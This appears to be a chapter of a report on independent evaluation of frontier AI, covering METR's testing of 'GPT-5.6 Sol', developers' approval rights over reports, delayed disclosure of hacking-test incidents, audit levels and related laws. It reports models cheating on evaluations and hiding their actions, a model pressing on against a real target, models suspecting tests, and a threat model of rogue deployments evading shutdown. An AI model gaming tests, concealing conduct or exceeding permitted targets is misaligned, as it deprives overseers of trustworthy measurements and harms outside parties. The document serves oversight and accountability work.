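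This happened with Sol. It cheated more often than any public model that METR had tested with its standard harness. In some runs it hid code in its early submissions that revealed the secret tests, and in one task it extracted source code that described the expected answer. METR calculated the horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of runs with cheating | Estimated horizon | 95% confidence interval |
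|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | None reported |

The lowest figure follows METR's usual rule. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the lowest figure would put Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, while the highest amounts to nearly seven working weeks. The suite has more than 100 tasks, and the longest take a person about a day.

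Counting cheating as failure may understate what Sol can do, while counting it as success treats finding a loophole the same as doing the work. Discarding the runs with cheating left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that matter most. METR considered none of the three figures a robust measurement, and said its own prompts and task instructions may have influenced how often the model cheated.

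METR still judged that Sol couldn't fully automate AI research and didn't reach the Critical level for self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework. Since its own measurement had failed, it relied on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on benchmark scores from OpenAI.

That conclusion may well be right, but it is less independent than it looks because the developer produced part of the evidence. The trend is also awkward to rely on, because one purpose of testing a new model is to find out whether it has departed from the trend. With more time, METR could have run a stronger test by closing the loopholes and rerunning the long tasks.

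METR also argued that OpenAI would probably notice worse misbehaviour than Sol's, because its monitoring had caught the model cheating and concealing its actions inside the company, and OpenAI had told METR about it. But this evidence comes from misbehaviour that was easy to see. Transformer points to an Apollo Research finding that Sol mentioned being tested far less often than GPT-5.5 did, which could mean that Sol was less aware of the tests or better at keeping quiet about them. METR warned that a future model with fewer visible faults might be more worrying, because training could have taught it to avoid detection.

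### Correcting facts, removing secrets and approving the text

Developers usually see an outside report before publication. What they may do with it varies a great deal.

| The developer's right | What it allows | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| To correct facts | The developer points out errors, and the tester decides what to change | The tester softens a true statement to keep the peace |
| To redact secrets | The developer removes confidential details, but not conclusions | A vague definition of "confidential" covers embarrassing evidence |
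| To approve the whole text | Nothing appears until the developer agrees | The developer can stop a report for any reason |

Suppose a draft states that a model deleted a user's files in 12 of 400 runs, and that the model's safeguards are therefore inadequate. A developer with a right to correct facts could show that the true number was 11. A right to redact would let it remove the name of an internal tool the model used. Only a right of approval would let it insist on removing the word "inadequate".

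OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to review and approve METR's post on Sol. METR reported the same condition for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. In a footnote, METR explains that the two sides had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check only for confidential material. METR says it did not change its conclusions or tone, or make any changes that it considered problematic. It was free to publish any part of the evaluation that depended only on public information.

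The clause doesn't show that OpenAI shaped the findings. The published summary includes results that a communications team would be unlikely to choose, such as the record rate of cheating. METR employee Lucas Sato has also said that an earlier report on an OpenAI model left out details of a checklist, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and background on an interim report, but that none of this affected the conclusions. Readers can't compare the drafts to check this, but METR's account is more believable because it disclosed the omissions voluntarily.

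Under the clause, OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that drew on non-public information. Nobody knows whether the informal understanding would have held if METR had found something serious enough to threaten the launch, which is when it would have mattered most. METR therefore tells readers not to treat the evaluation as robust oversight that the public can rely on.

After Sol's release, METR could have repeated the time-horizon test as an ordinary customer and published the result, but it would not have had access to the raw reasoning, the railfree version or OpenAI's account of incidents inside the company.

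Letting developers approve reports before publication distorts the public record even if every published report is accurate. Suppose outsiders test 100 models and find a serious problem in 20, and developers block half of those 20 reports. Readers then see 90 reports, of which 10 (11%) describe a serious problem, so such problems seem about half as common as they are. A published report is still good evidence about the model it covers, but readers can't conclude much from the lack of a bad report.

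### Codenames and careful answers

A tester's own secrecy rules also limit what the public hears, and METR's are unusually well documented. When a developer gives METR an unreleased model, METR invents an animal codename for it, such as "playful-panda". Staff use the codename even when everyone in the conversation knows which model it is, and they call the developer "playful-panda lab".

New METR employees practise deflecting awkward questions in individual mock sessions. The policy warns about less obvious leaks, such as a meeting title on a room's booking screen or a bet on a public prediction market. Even confirming that METR doesn't have access to a model can help people narrow down which models it does have. METR keeps a log of slips and near-misses.

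METR's staff may comment on developers only on the basis of public information. They may say that a company's safety policy lacks a component METR recommends, or that METR found one company's model better than another's at a type of task. Outside official communication, METR asks them to avoid sweeping statements, for example that no company's model comes close to some ability. Someone who has just tested an unreleased model could reveal a lot with such a remark.

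These rules are reasonable, and a tester without them would soon lose access. But they mean that the few outsiders who know an unreleased model can warn people only through the official report, which the developer controlled in Sol's case. The rules also make gaps in METR's list hard to interpret. None of the 15 reports covers a model from Google, Meta or xAI. METR may not have evaluated their models before release, or it may have done so and published nothing.

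Secrecy also depends on the tester's computer security. In August 2026, METR's *Updates* reported two security incidents from earlier that year. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and later systematically probed METR's publicly accessible systems. METR believes the attackers saw nothing sensitive.

### One report on four developers

METR had better terms for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw reasoning, and a good deal of non-public information about how they use and monitor AI. METR assessed each company as a whole, so its deadline didn't depend on a launch date.

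METR asked whether AI agents inside the companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without anyone's knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents could plausibly start a small one, but couldn't make it withstand serious attempts to shut it down.

METR first wrote a private report for each company. The companies then approved the non-public information that METR wanted to use in its public report, which amounts to a right to redact. They had no right to approve the public report itself. METR sent them a draft a week before publication as a courtesy, and made minor edits for accuracy or to add information.

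Other terms were weaker. Any company could leave without public notice until it approved the use of its information, so readers can't know whether a fifth company started and left before the report named the other four. METR also mentioned redactions only if it thought them highly relevant to its conclusions, and companies removed some interesting supporting details without any notice in the report.

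METR says openly that it accepted this because it needs good relations with the companies, and that this need affected both the design of the exercise and smaller decisions. It avoided inviting comparisons between companies, so readers can't tell which of the four has the weakest controls. It also sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. Leaving out a claim one can't defend is ordinary caution, but leaving one out for lack of relevance is riskier, because relevance is a judgement and METR had a motive to find unflattering claims irrelevant.

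The better terms didn't apply to the Sol evaluation in June, which again required approval. METR ran a second risk exercise from August to October 2026.

METR depends on developers for access, but it has still criticised one openly. Anthropic had argued that its models posed very little risk of catastrophe through automated research. In a May 2026 review, METR (2026) found that Anthropic had not adequately supported this conclusion. METR later updated the review but kept both versions online, with an appendix on the differences.

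### Government testers

Government institutes such as AISI and CAISI can bring knowledge that companies lack. The Frontier Model Forum considers outside testing particularly helpful in classified fields, where a developer may have neither the data nor the expertise to judge a result. A government can also pass a warning to its own security services without publishing it.

However, official status doesn't guarantee better access. METR could read Sol's raw reasoning, but AISI couldn't read GPT-5's in its sabotage tests. The institutes also work under the same launch schedules as other testers.

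Publication is more complicated for a government because the developer may want its trade secrets removed, and officials may want to remove details that would help an attacker. A report should state separately what each could correct, redact or block. AISI stated which models' reasoning it could read, which is a good start because it shows readers where the institute could have missed something.

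### How long people waited to hear about incidents

In the spring and summer of 2026, agents in several confidential hacking tests reached the real systems of outside companies. Some of the tests ran in environments supplied by Irregular, a security firm that works for several developers. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. The affected companies had no part in the tests and no contract with anyone involved.

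| Test | When it happened | When the developer learned of it | When the public learned of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, with Irregular | From April | 23–24 July | 30 July |
| OpenAI, with Irregular | May | 29 July | 4 August |
| Meta, with Irregular | May | Late July | First week of August |
| Google, with Irregular | May | Late July | 18 September |
| OpenAI's model, tested by AISI | 25–28 July | 3 August | 4 August |

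The dates for May come from *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026), which reports that Irregular treats all four companies' cases as a single issue.

Anthropic gives the most detailed timeline. It began its review only after OpenAI had disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six that had led to unauthorised access at three organisations. It contacted the organisations on 27 July, four days after starting the review, and disclosed the incidents publicly three days later.

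Anthropic acted quickly once it had looked, but by then the earliest incident was about three to four months old. The two organisations it managed to reach hadn't noticed anything, so until then they had no reason to change their passwords or check what was missing. In *Anthropic, OpenAI cyber failures raise concerns over US national security* (Gallagher, Manson and Robertson), the former US defence official Gregory Allen observes that Anthropic found the intrusions because it went looking, and that nobody knows how common such events are.

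AISI detected its case much faster, mainly because it was monitoring the test. Staff noticed unusual data transfers three days after the test began and contained the activity within about an hour. AISI then took six days to inform OpenAI, which published an account the next day. OpenAI (2026) counts 19 events in that test, two of them involving its own model. Martin (2026), in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*, reports that Anthropic's Mythos 5 was also involved.

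Google's delay is the hardest to defend. By Constantin's account, Irregular told the developers concerned in late July, and Google confirmed its case about seven weeks later, when Bloomberg reported it. A developer may have good reason to wait a few days for the affected company to repair its systems, since an early announcement could attract other attackers. But Irregular told Martin in early August that it had "no current open issues", and three rivals had already described the same fault. Google may have privately warned the affected companies much earlier, but no date for such a warning is public.

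Irregular's silence also misled people. When Martin asked in August whether other clients had been affected, the firm wouldn't answer, although by its later account it had already informed all the developers. It may have owed Google confidentiality. Irregular's own review, *Addressing Recent Incidents*, gave no total number of incidents and added nothing to what the developers had disclosed, according to The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*.

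As a result, the public heard about separate breakouts when the common cause was one faulty test environment. Constantin argues that this common cause makes the story about managing a supplier rather than about the models' abilities. That is mostly right, but Anthropic found that one of its models kept going after recognising that its target was real, and a configuration error doesn't explain that behaviour.

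A confidentiality agreement creates a bad incentive, because silence about the results protects the tester's business and the developer's reputation. The people who most need to know the results are outside the agreement and may not even know that a test took place.

### Contract terms an evaluator should seek

OpenAI said in August that it would review its terms for outside testing, including how the parties report incidents. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right*, a commentary for security professionals, argues that a tester who later discovers that shared software was faulty should have to tell every client whose tests ran on it. Under ordinary contracts, a client usually hears about a fault only if it affected that client's own test.

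An evaluator has most influence before it signs, and should ask for the following:

- The developer gets a fixed period, such as a week, to comment on a draft. If it doesn't reply, the evaluator may publish.
- The contract lists the kinds of information that the developer may redact. Test results and conclusions about risk aren't on the list. The report marks each redaction, and the evaluator may state whether it weakens the evidence.
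- The evaluator may disclose that the test took place, and that the developer withdrew if it did.
- The developer identifies the exact version under test and reports any later change. The evaluator may repeat part of the test on the version that the public will get.
- Access includes the raw reasoning and a version without refusals where the test needs them. It lasts for a minimum number of days, with extra time if cheating or a broken task spoils the results.
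- Both sides keep a dated record of every run, with the software version, the network settings, the permitted targets and the safeguards in force. The evaluator can then find out which old runs a newly discovered fault affected.
- If an agent reaches someone else's systems, either side may warn the owner at once without the other's consent. A public account follows by a set date, unless the owner needs more time for repairs.
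- The agreement covers several releases, so that the developer can't end access immediately after one critical report.

Many developers will refuse some of these. The evaluator should give up the freedom to warn affected outsiders last, because without it the evaluator may have to choose between breaking its contract and leaving those outsiders' systems exposed. If the developer insists on approving the text, the evaluator can still ask for the right to publish anything based on public information and to tell readers about the approval clause, as METR had with OpenAI.

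### Warning signs for readers

A launch announcement that mentions outside testing without linking to the outsider's own report deserves suspicion, because the developer may have quoted only the one reassuring sentence. If there is a report, its note on independence is worth reading before the results. METR's notes on Sol and on the Frontier Risk Report are unusually candid, and a report without such a note may have been written under worse terms.

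Readers should also check what evidence supports a reassuring conclusion. It may rest largely on the developer's information if the outsider's own measurement failed, as with Sol, or if the outsider tested only an early version or one that refused the tasks. A single headline score with no account of cheating is another bad sign, because three defensible ways of counting gave results for Sol that differed more than twentyfold.

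Dates can also reveal problems. An access period of a few days leaves little time to repair broken tasks, and a report published months after an incident raises the question of who knew about it in the meantime. When several companies that share a contractor announce similar accidents one after another, readers should ask the contractor how many clients used the same test environment.

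## Standards and laws on independent evaluation

Most outside testers have had to negotiate terms privately with each developer. Shared standards and laws could set minimum terms for all testers. How much they would help depends on whether they can expose the biases that confidential testing allows, such as a flattering choice of model version, an unreported bad result, or a conclusion the tester softened to keep its access.

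### What counts as an audit

The fullest proposal is *Frontier AI Auditing*, which 48 researchers published in January 2026. It distinguishes evaluation, which measures something (such as how many hacking tasks an agent can solve), from verification, which checks whether a specific claim is true (such as that the company followed its own release rules after seeing the result). In a frontier AI audit, a third party with deep, secure access to non-public information verifies the developer's safety and security claims and evaluates its systems and practices against relevant standards.

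Most outside tests fall short of this because they cover one model and reveal little about the company. The paper warns of "abstraction errors", in which an auditor is right about the part it examined but wrong about the whole. An auditor may test the public model and miss a riskier internal one. The company may add a tool or relax a filter a week after the test. A model that refuses harmful requests in a chat may still do harm as an agent that chains many tool calls. And a company with a secure product may protect its model weights poorly.

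Some of the authors have an interest in the proposal because audits would bring work to their organisations. The corresponding author, Miles Brundage, heads AVERI, which launched in the same month as the paper, according to MINT's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). Others work at METR and Apollo Research.

### The four AI Assurance Levels

The paper grades audits by how confident the auditor can be in the conclusion. An audit can therefore receive a high level even if it finds that the company's safeguards are poor. The costs below are the paper's own rough estimates.

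| Level | Typical length | Estimated cost | When feasible, as of January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited assurance | A few weeks to a few months | $300,000 to $600,000 | Already |
| AAL-2, moderate assurance | Several months or more | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high assurance | Several years | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high assurance | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

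At AAL-1, the auditor examines a single system. It can query several versions of the model, read the model's reasoning and switch off the safety filters. It also sees some internal documents and interviews key staff. This access is enough to find dangerous skills that standard tests reveal, and glaring gaps between the company's policies and its documents. But the auditor largely trusts the company's statements, so it can't detect a hidden system or a practice that differs from the documents. The paper counts METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage report among the first audits at this level.

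METR had much of the access that AAL-1 calls for when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's right to approve the text is harder to reconcile with the proposal, which would let a company correct facts and respond to draft conclusions but not unduly influence them. The final record would include the company's objections where appropriate, so readers could see what it had asked for.

At AAL-2, the auditor relies mainly on evidence it has gathered itself. It sees samples of the training and test logs, records of computing use, and the company's unredacted safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough. It also checks that the audited model is the one customers get, and repeats a sample of the company's internal tests.

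This is the first level at which, according to the paper, an auditor should catch a company that reports only its favourable results. The auditor may still miss some cases. Suppose a company ran 40 internal tests and misreported 2 of them. An auditor that repeats 10 of the 40, chosen at random, has only a 44% chance of including at least one of the misreported tests. The auditor also can't pick a test that the company left off the list.

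AAL-3 removes most of that problem by covering everything the company does. The auditor stays for years and may examine any system or decision. It monitors the models continuously and tracks how the company uses its computing power. If the declared training runs and products explain only 85% of the chips' working time, for example, the auditor can ask how the chips spent the other 15%. An audit at this level should uncover most concealment, including large undisclosed training runs, but it could still fail if the company had tampered with the monitoring. Someone other than the audited company must pay for an AAL-3 audit.

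AAL-4 assumes that the company, or even a state, is trying hard to cheat. Several separately chosen teams would make unannounced inspections, use tamper-evident logs and take some chips apart to look for alterations. Employees could earn a bounty for reporting undeclared computing power. The paper proposes this level for uses such as checking an agreement between the United States and China, where ordinary commercial trust would not be enough.

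The paper recommends AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. At AAL-1, selective disclosure would mostly go undetected. It would help if auditors followed the paper's proposal to draw a negative conclusion when a company refuses access without a good reason, as financial auditors do.

### What older industries suggest

Governments have often made checks compulsory only after a disaster. The United States began to require approval of drugs before sale after a medicine called Elixir Sulfanilamide killed more than 100 people in 1937. Companies sometimes pay for tests voluntarily, as they do with Underwriters Laboratories, which certifies consumer products. This can work when buyers avoid products without a trusted certificate, but few buyers of AI agents demand anything similar yet.

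Aviation's strict rules did not prevent the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, which *Frontier AI Auditing* links to excessive self-certification. A legal duty to have a product checked offers little protection if the manufacturer does much of the checking.

Financial auditing is the closest comparison, since accountants have long reviewed confidential records and published conclusions that outsiders rely on. The paper uses the collapses of Enron and Wirecard to illustrate the danger of auditors earning most of their revenue from a few large clients. Other fields often treat a client as a threat to independence if it supplies more than 10% or 15% of an auditor's fees. An auditor paid equally by every client would need at least ten clients to stay within the 10% limit and seven to stay within the 15% limit. There may not be that many frontier developers willing to pay, so the paper suggests a higher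 limit or income from other work.

The comparison is also imperfect because an accountant can check a balance sheet against detailed rules, while the paper concedes that frontier AI has no accepted criteria that are detailed enough. Until such criteria exist, an auditor may have to judge a company largely by its own promises, which would make it easy for a company that promises little to pass.

### Four more texts and their authors

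The other main texts are narrower, and each deals best with the problems its authors face.

| Text | Written by | The tester's independence | What it adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum's report, 2025 | The developers' industry body | Asks for independence of judgement | Ways to check a developer's own tests |
| OpenAI's playbook, 2026 | A company that outsiders test | Sets no terms on payment or the right to publish | Detailed advice on settings and invalid scores |
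| AEF-1, 2025 | Evaluators | Payment may not depend on the result, and evaluators disclose conflicts of interest | Freedom to choose the methods |
| International network's best practice, 2026 | Government bodies | Has no section on it | A procedure for running automated tests |

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, and Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. Its report describes what members do or have considered, and says these practices are not prescribed standards. Its advice on repeating a developer's tests is sound. Assessors usually concentrate on results that are surprising, critical to safety or close to a danger threshold, where a small error could change the decision. But the report lets developers decide when an outsider would be useful, even though a developer whose result fell just below a danger threshold has the most to lose from a second measurement.

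OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) gives the best technical advice of the four. It recommends that evaluators state whether they are estimating the most a model can do, comparing models, or testing safeguards, because each requires a different harness. It also recommends that they report how they looked for shortcuts, refusals, contamination, broken tasks, and sandbagging (deliberate underperformance).

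An evaluation's result can depend on which successes count and how many tokens the agent may use. METR first put GPT-5.4's time horizon at about 13 hours, but the figure fell to about 6 after reviewers removed successes that came from shortcuts. In one of AISI's hacking tests, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at 100 million.

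Apollo Research told GPT-5.5 that high scores might lead its developer to block its release or make it unlearn skills. The model still answered correctly, but in 52% of those runs its reasoning showed moderate or stronger signs that it suspected an alignment test, compared with none of the control runs. The good behaviour is therefore weaker evidence than it seems, and only a tester that could read the reasoning would have known this.

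The playbook also serves OpenAI's interests in places. The company asks outsiders to run at least a baseline test of its models in Codex, its own harness, which is sensible because customers use Codex. But the playbook also offers the command-line version as a common harness for comparing different companies' coding agents, and it may suit OpenAI's models best because OpenAI built it. The playbook also doesn't address who pays the tester or who approves the report, so an evaluator could follow all of its advice and still be unable to publish a bad result. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* presents the playbook as a contribution to common standards, and standards bodies that adopt it will need to add rules on payment and approval.

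The AI Evaluator Forum released a standard called AEF-1 when it launched in December 2025. Its eight founding members include METR, AVERI and Meridian Labs. According to *Frontier AI Auditing*, AEF-1 rules out payment that depends on the findings and requires evaluators to disclose conflicts of interest, including financial dependence. It also lets evaluators define their own measures and decide what counts as success. The forum wants evaluators and developers to use it as a starting point for contracts. But the standard is voluntary, so an evaluator that insists on it may lose the job to one that doesn't.

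The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science published its best practice in July 2026. It is of limited use here because it doesn't cover agent tests, attacks on safeguards or the interpretation of results. Two of its recommendations would still help. Evaluators should check automatic scoring against human judgement on a representative sample, and they should record every change to the test procedure, with the reason and the effect on the results. Readers of that record could see whether someone had adjusted the test until the score looked right. The network hasn't settled what a report should look like, and AISI lists how flexible report templates should be among the open questions.

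None of the four would reliably expose a test that somebody ran and then dropped. *PREP-Eval v1.0*, a protocol for planning evaluations, comes closer. Evaluators register their plan before they start, then document and justify any departure from it. For a confidential test, they could leave the plan with a trusted outsider, who would open it on an agreed date. If the plan lists six tests and the report covers four, readers will know to ask about the other two. Registration wouldn't catch a developer that tries the tests in secret first and registers only those that went well.

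### Laws and promises

#### The European Union

The EU's AI Act has a voluntary code of practice for developers of general-purpose models. Developers that sign it must have independent outsiders evaluate their riskiest models, and can use the code to show that they comply with the Act. When *Frontier AI Auditing* came out, many developers had signed, but Meta and the Chinese companies had not.

The developer looks for its own evaluator and would normally have to pay them, unless the evaluator has other funding. The developer reports to the EU's AI Office, while the public gets at most a summary. A developer that breaks the Act's rules for these models risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

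The code also requires evaluations to be reproducible and to be valid both within the test and in real conditions. These rules could expose a poorly designed test, and the AI Office can ask questions that the public can't.

But developers must use outside evaluators only to the extent that they can find qualified ones, which could become a large exception. *Frontier AI Auditing* estimated that only a few hundred people worked full-time on outside safety evaluation of frontier AI. METR had 21 to 50 staff and Apollo Research 15 to 20. A developer could truthfully report that no qualified evaluator was available. It might also reject an available evaluator as unqualified, and the AI Office would have to decide whether the rejection was justified.

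#### Illinois and California

Illinois SB 315 provides for annual independent audits from 2028. A yearly audit suits parts of a company that change slowly, such as its safety culture and decision-making, but it is too slow to catch problems before a release. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, shelved GPT-6.1 Astra and launched GPT-6.2 Astra within about three months, so an annual auditor might not look at any of them until long afterwards. The auditor could still check whether the company had followed its own rules each time, if given access to the unpublished results. Much also depends on who picks and pays the auditor, because a company that does both can replace a strict one after a bad year, even when the law requires an audit.

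California's SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would have given developers an incentive to have their AI models certified. The state's attorney general could have approved private bodies to issue certificates, which developers could then have used as a defence in some lawsuits over injury or damage. Because developers would have chosen among the approved bodies, those bodies might have competed by being lenient. A carelessly issued certificate would also have done more harm than a careless test report, because it could have caused an injured person to lose their case.

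A separate bill, AB 1405, proposed a public registry of AI auditors. If the registry also listed auditors' clients and past employers, readers could look for ties between auditors and the companies they audit. But the registry wouldn't change who pays auditors or reveal what companies had withheld from them.

#### The White House accord and embedded evaluators

In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary accord at the White House. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord has no legal force, so a company that ignored it could be embarrassed but would face no penalty. It could spread good practices, but it can't force a company to disclose results that would hurt it.

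Anthropic also promised that month to let third-party evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to do the same. These evaluators might see problems during training, long before an outsider with two weeks of access would. They might also notice tests that the company runs but doesn't report.

Evaluators who work inside a company for years resemble AAL-3 auditors, but an AAL-3 audit also requires the authority to examine anything and payment from someone other than the company. A company that voluntarily promises access can choose the evaluators, limit what they see, and send them away. Readers should therefore check who appointed the evaluators, who pays them, how long they stay, and what they may publish without permission.

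### Deep access and distance

Supporters of embedded evaluators argue that an outsider who sees only the public product can't know much about a company's risks. The company may use its most capable models only internally, and public statements leave out how the tests were run and possibly the worst results. METR, for example, learned of some of Sol's misbehaviour inside OpenAI only because OpenAI told it.

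Critics worry that evaluators who work closely with a company for a long time get to know the staff, hope to return, and may come to share the company's view of which risks are serious. METR has admitted that its need for good relations affected its report on four companies. Evaluators who grow too close to a company could grade it much as it grades itself. At a Stanford workshop, Rumman Chowdhury, who leads the evaluation group Humane Intelligence, criticised a system in which "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves", according to Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations*.

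Some tests also work better without the company's involvement. For example, a tester might check whether a company notices an attacker who splits a harmful project into innocent-looking pieces and spreads them over ten accounts. The company may treat the tester's accounts differently if it can identify them, so the tester needs ordinary accounts. The tester may also need legal protection, because the test may break the company's terms of use. Testers with only public access can also work in much larger numbers and don't need permission to publish.

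Deep access makes evaluators dependent mainly because the developer can take it away. A law that guaranteed access for a fixed term would reduce that dependence, but the history of financial auditing suggests it wouldn't be enough. Enron's auditors had a recognised right to see the books, yet they still depended on the client's fees. Who appoints and pays the evaluator therefore matters as much as access. An insurer could do both, and it has a reason to want accurate evaluations because it loses money if it underestimates a risk. A regulator or a pooled fund like the one Koivula and Tlaie propose could also do both. *Frontier AI Auditing* finds little evidence on how well such arrangements work and recommends none of them yet, though it asks for progress by the end of 2026.

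Even an honest evaluator working outside a company can report only what it finds, and a company with something to hide can let it search in the wrong place. An evaluator embedded in the company can at least ask to see the unpublished tests and report a refusal.

The two approaches can check each other. One team could work inside the company while a second, with separate funding and no privileged access, tests the released model. If the second team finds a serious fault that the first never mentioned, the company hid it, the first team missed it, or someone kept it out of the report. An outside body with access to the first team's unredacted report could find out which.
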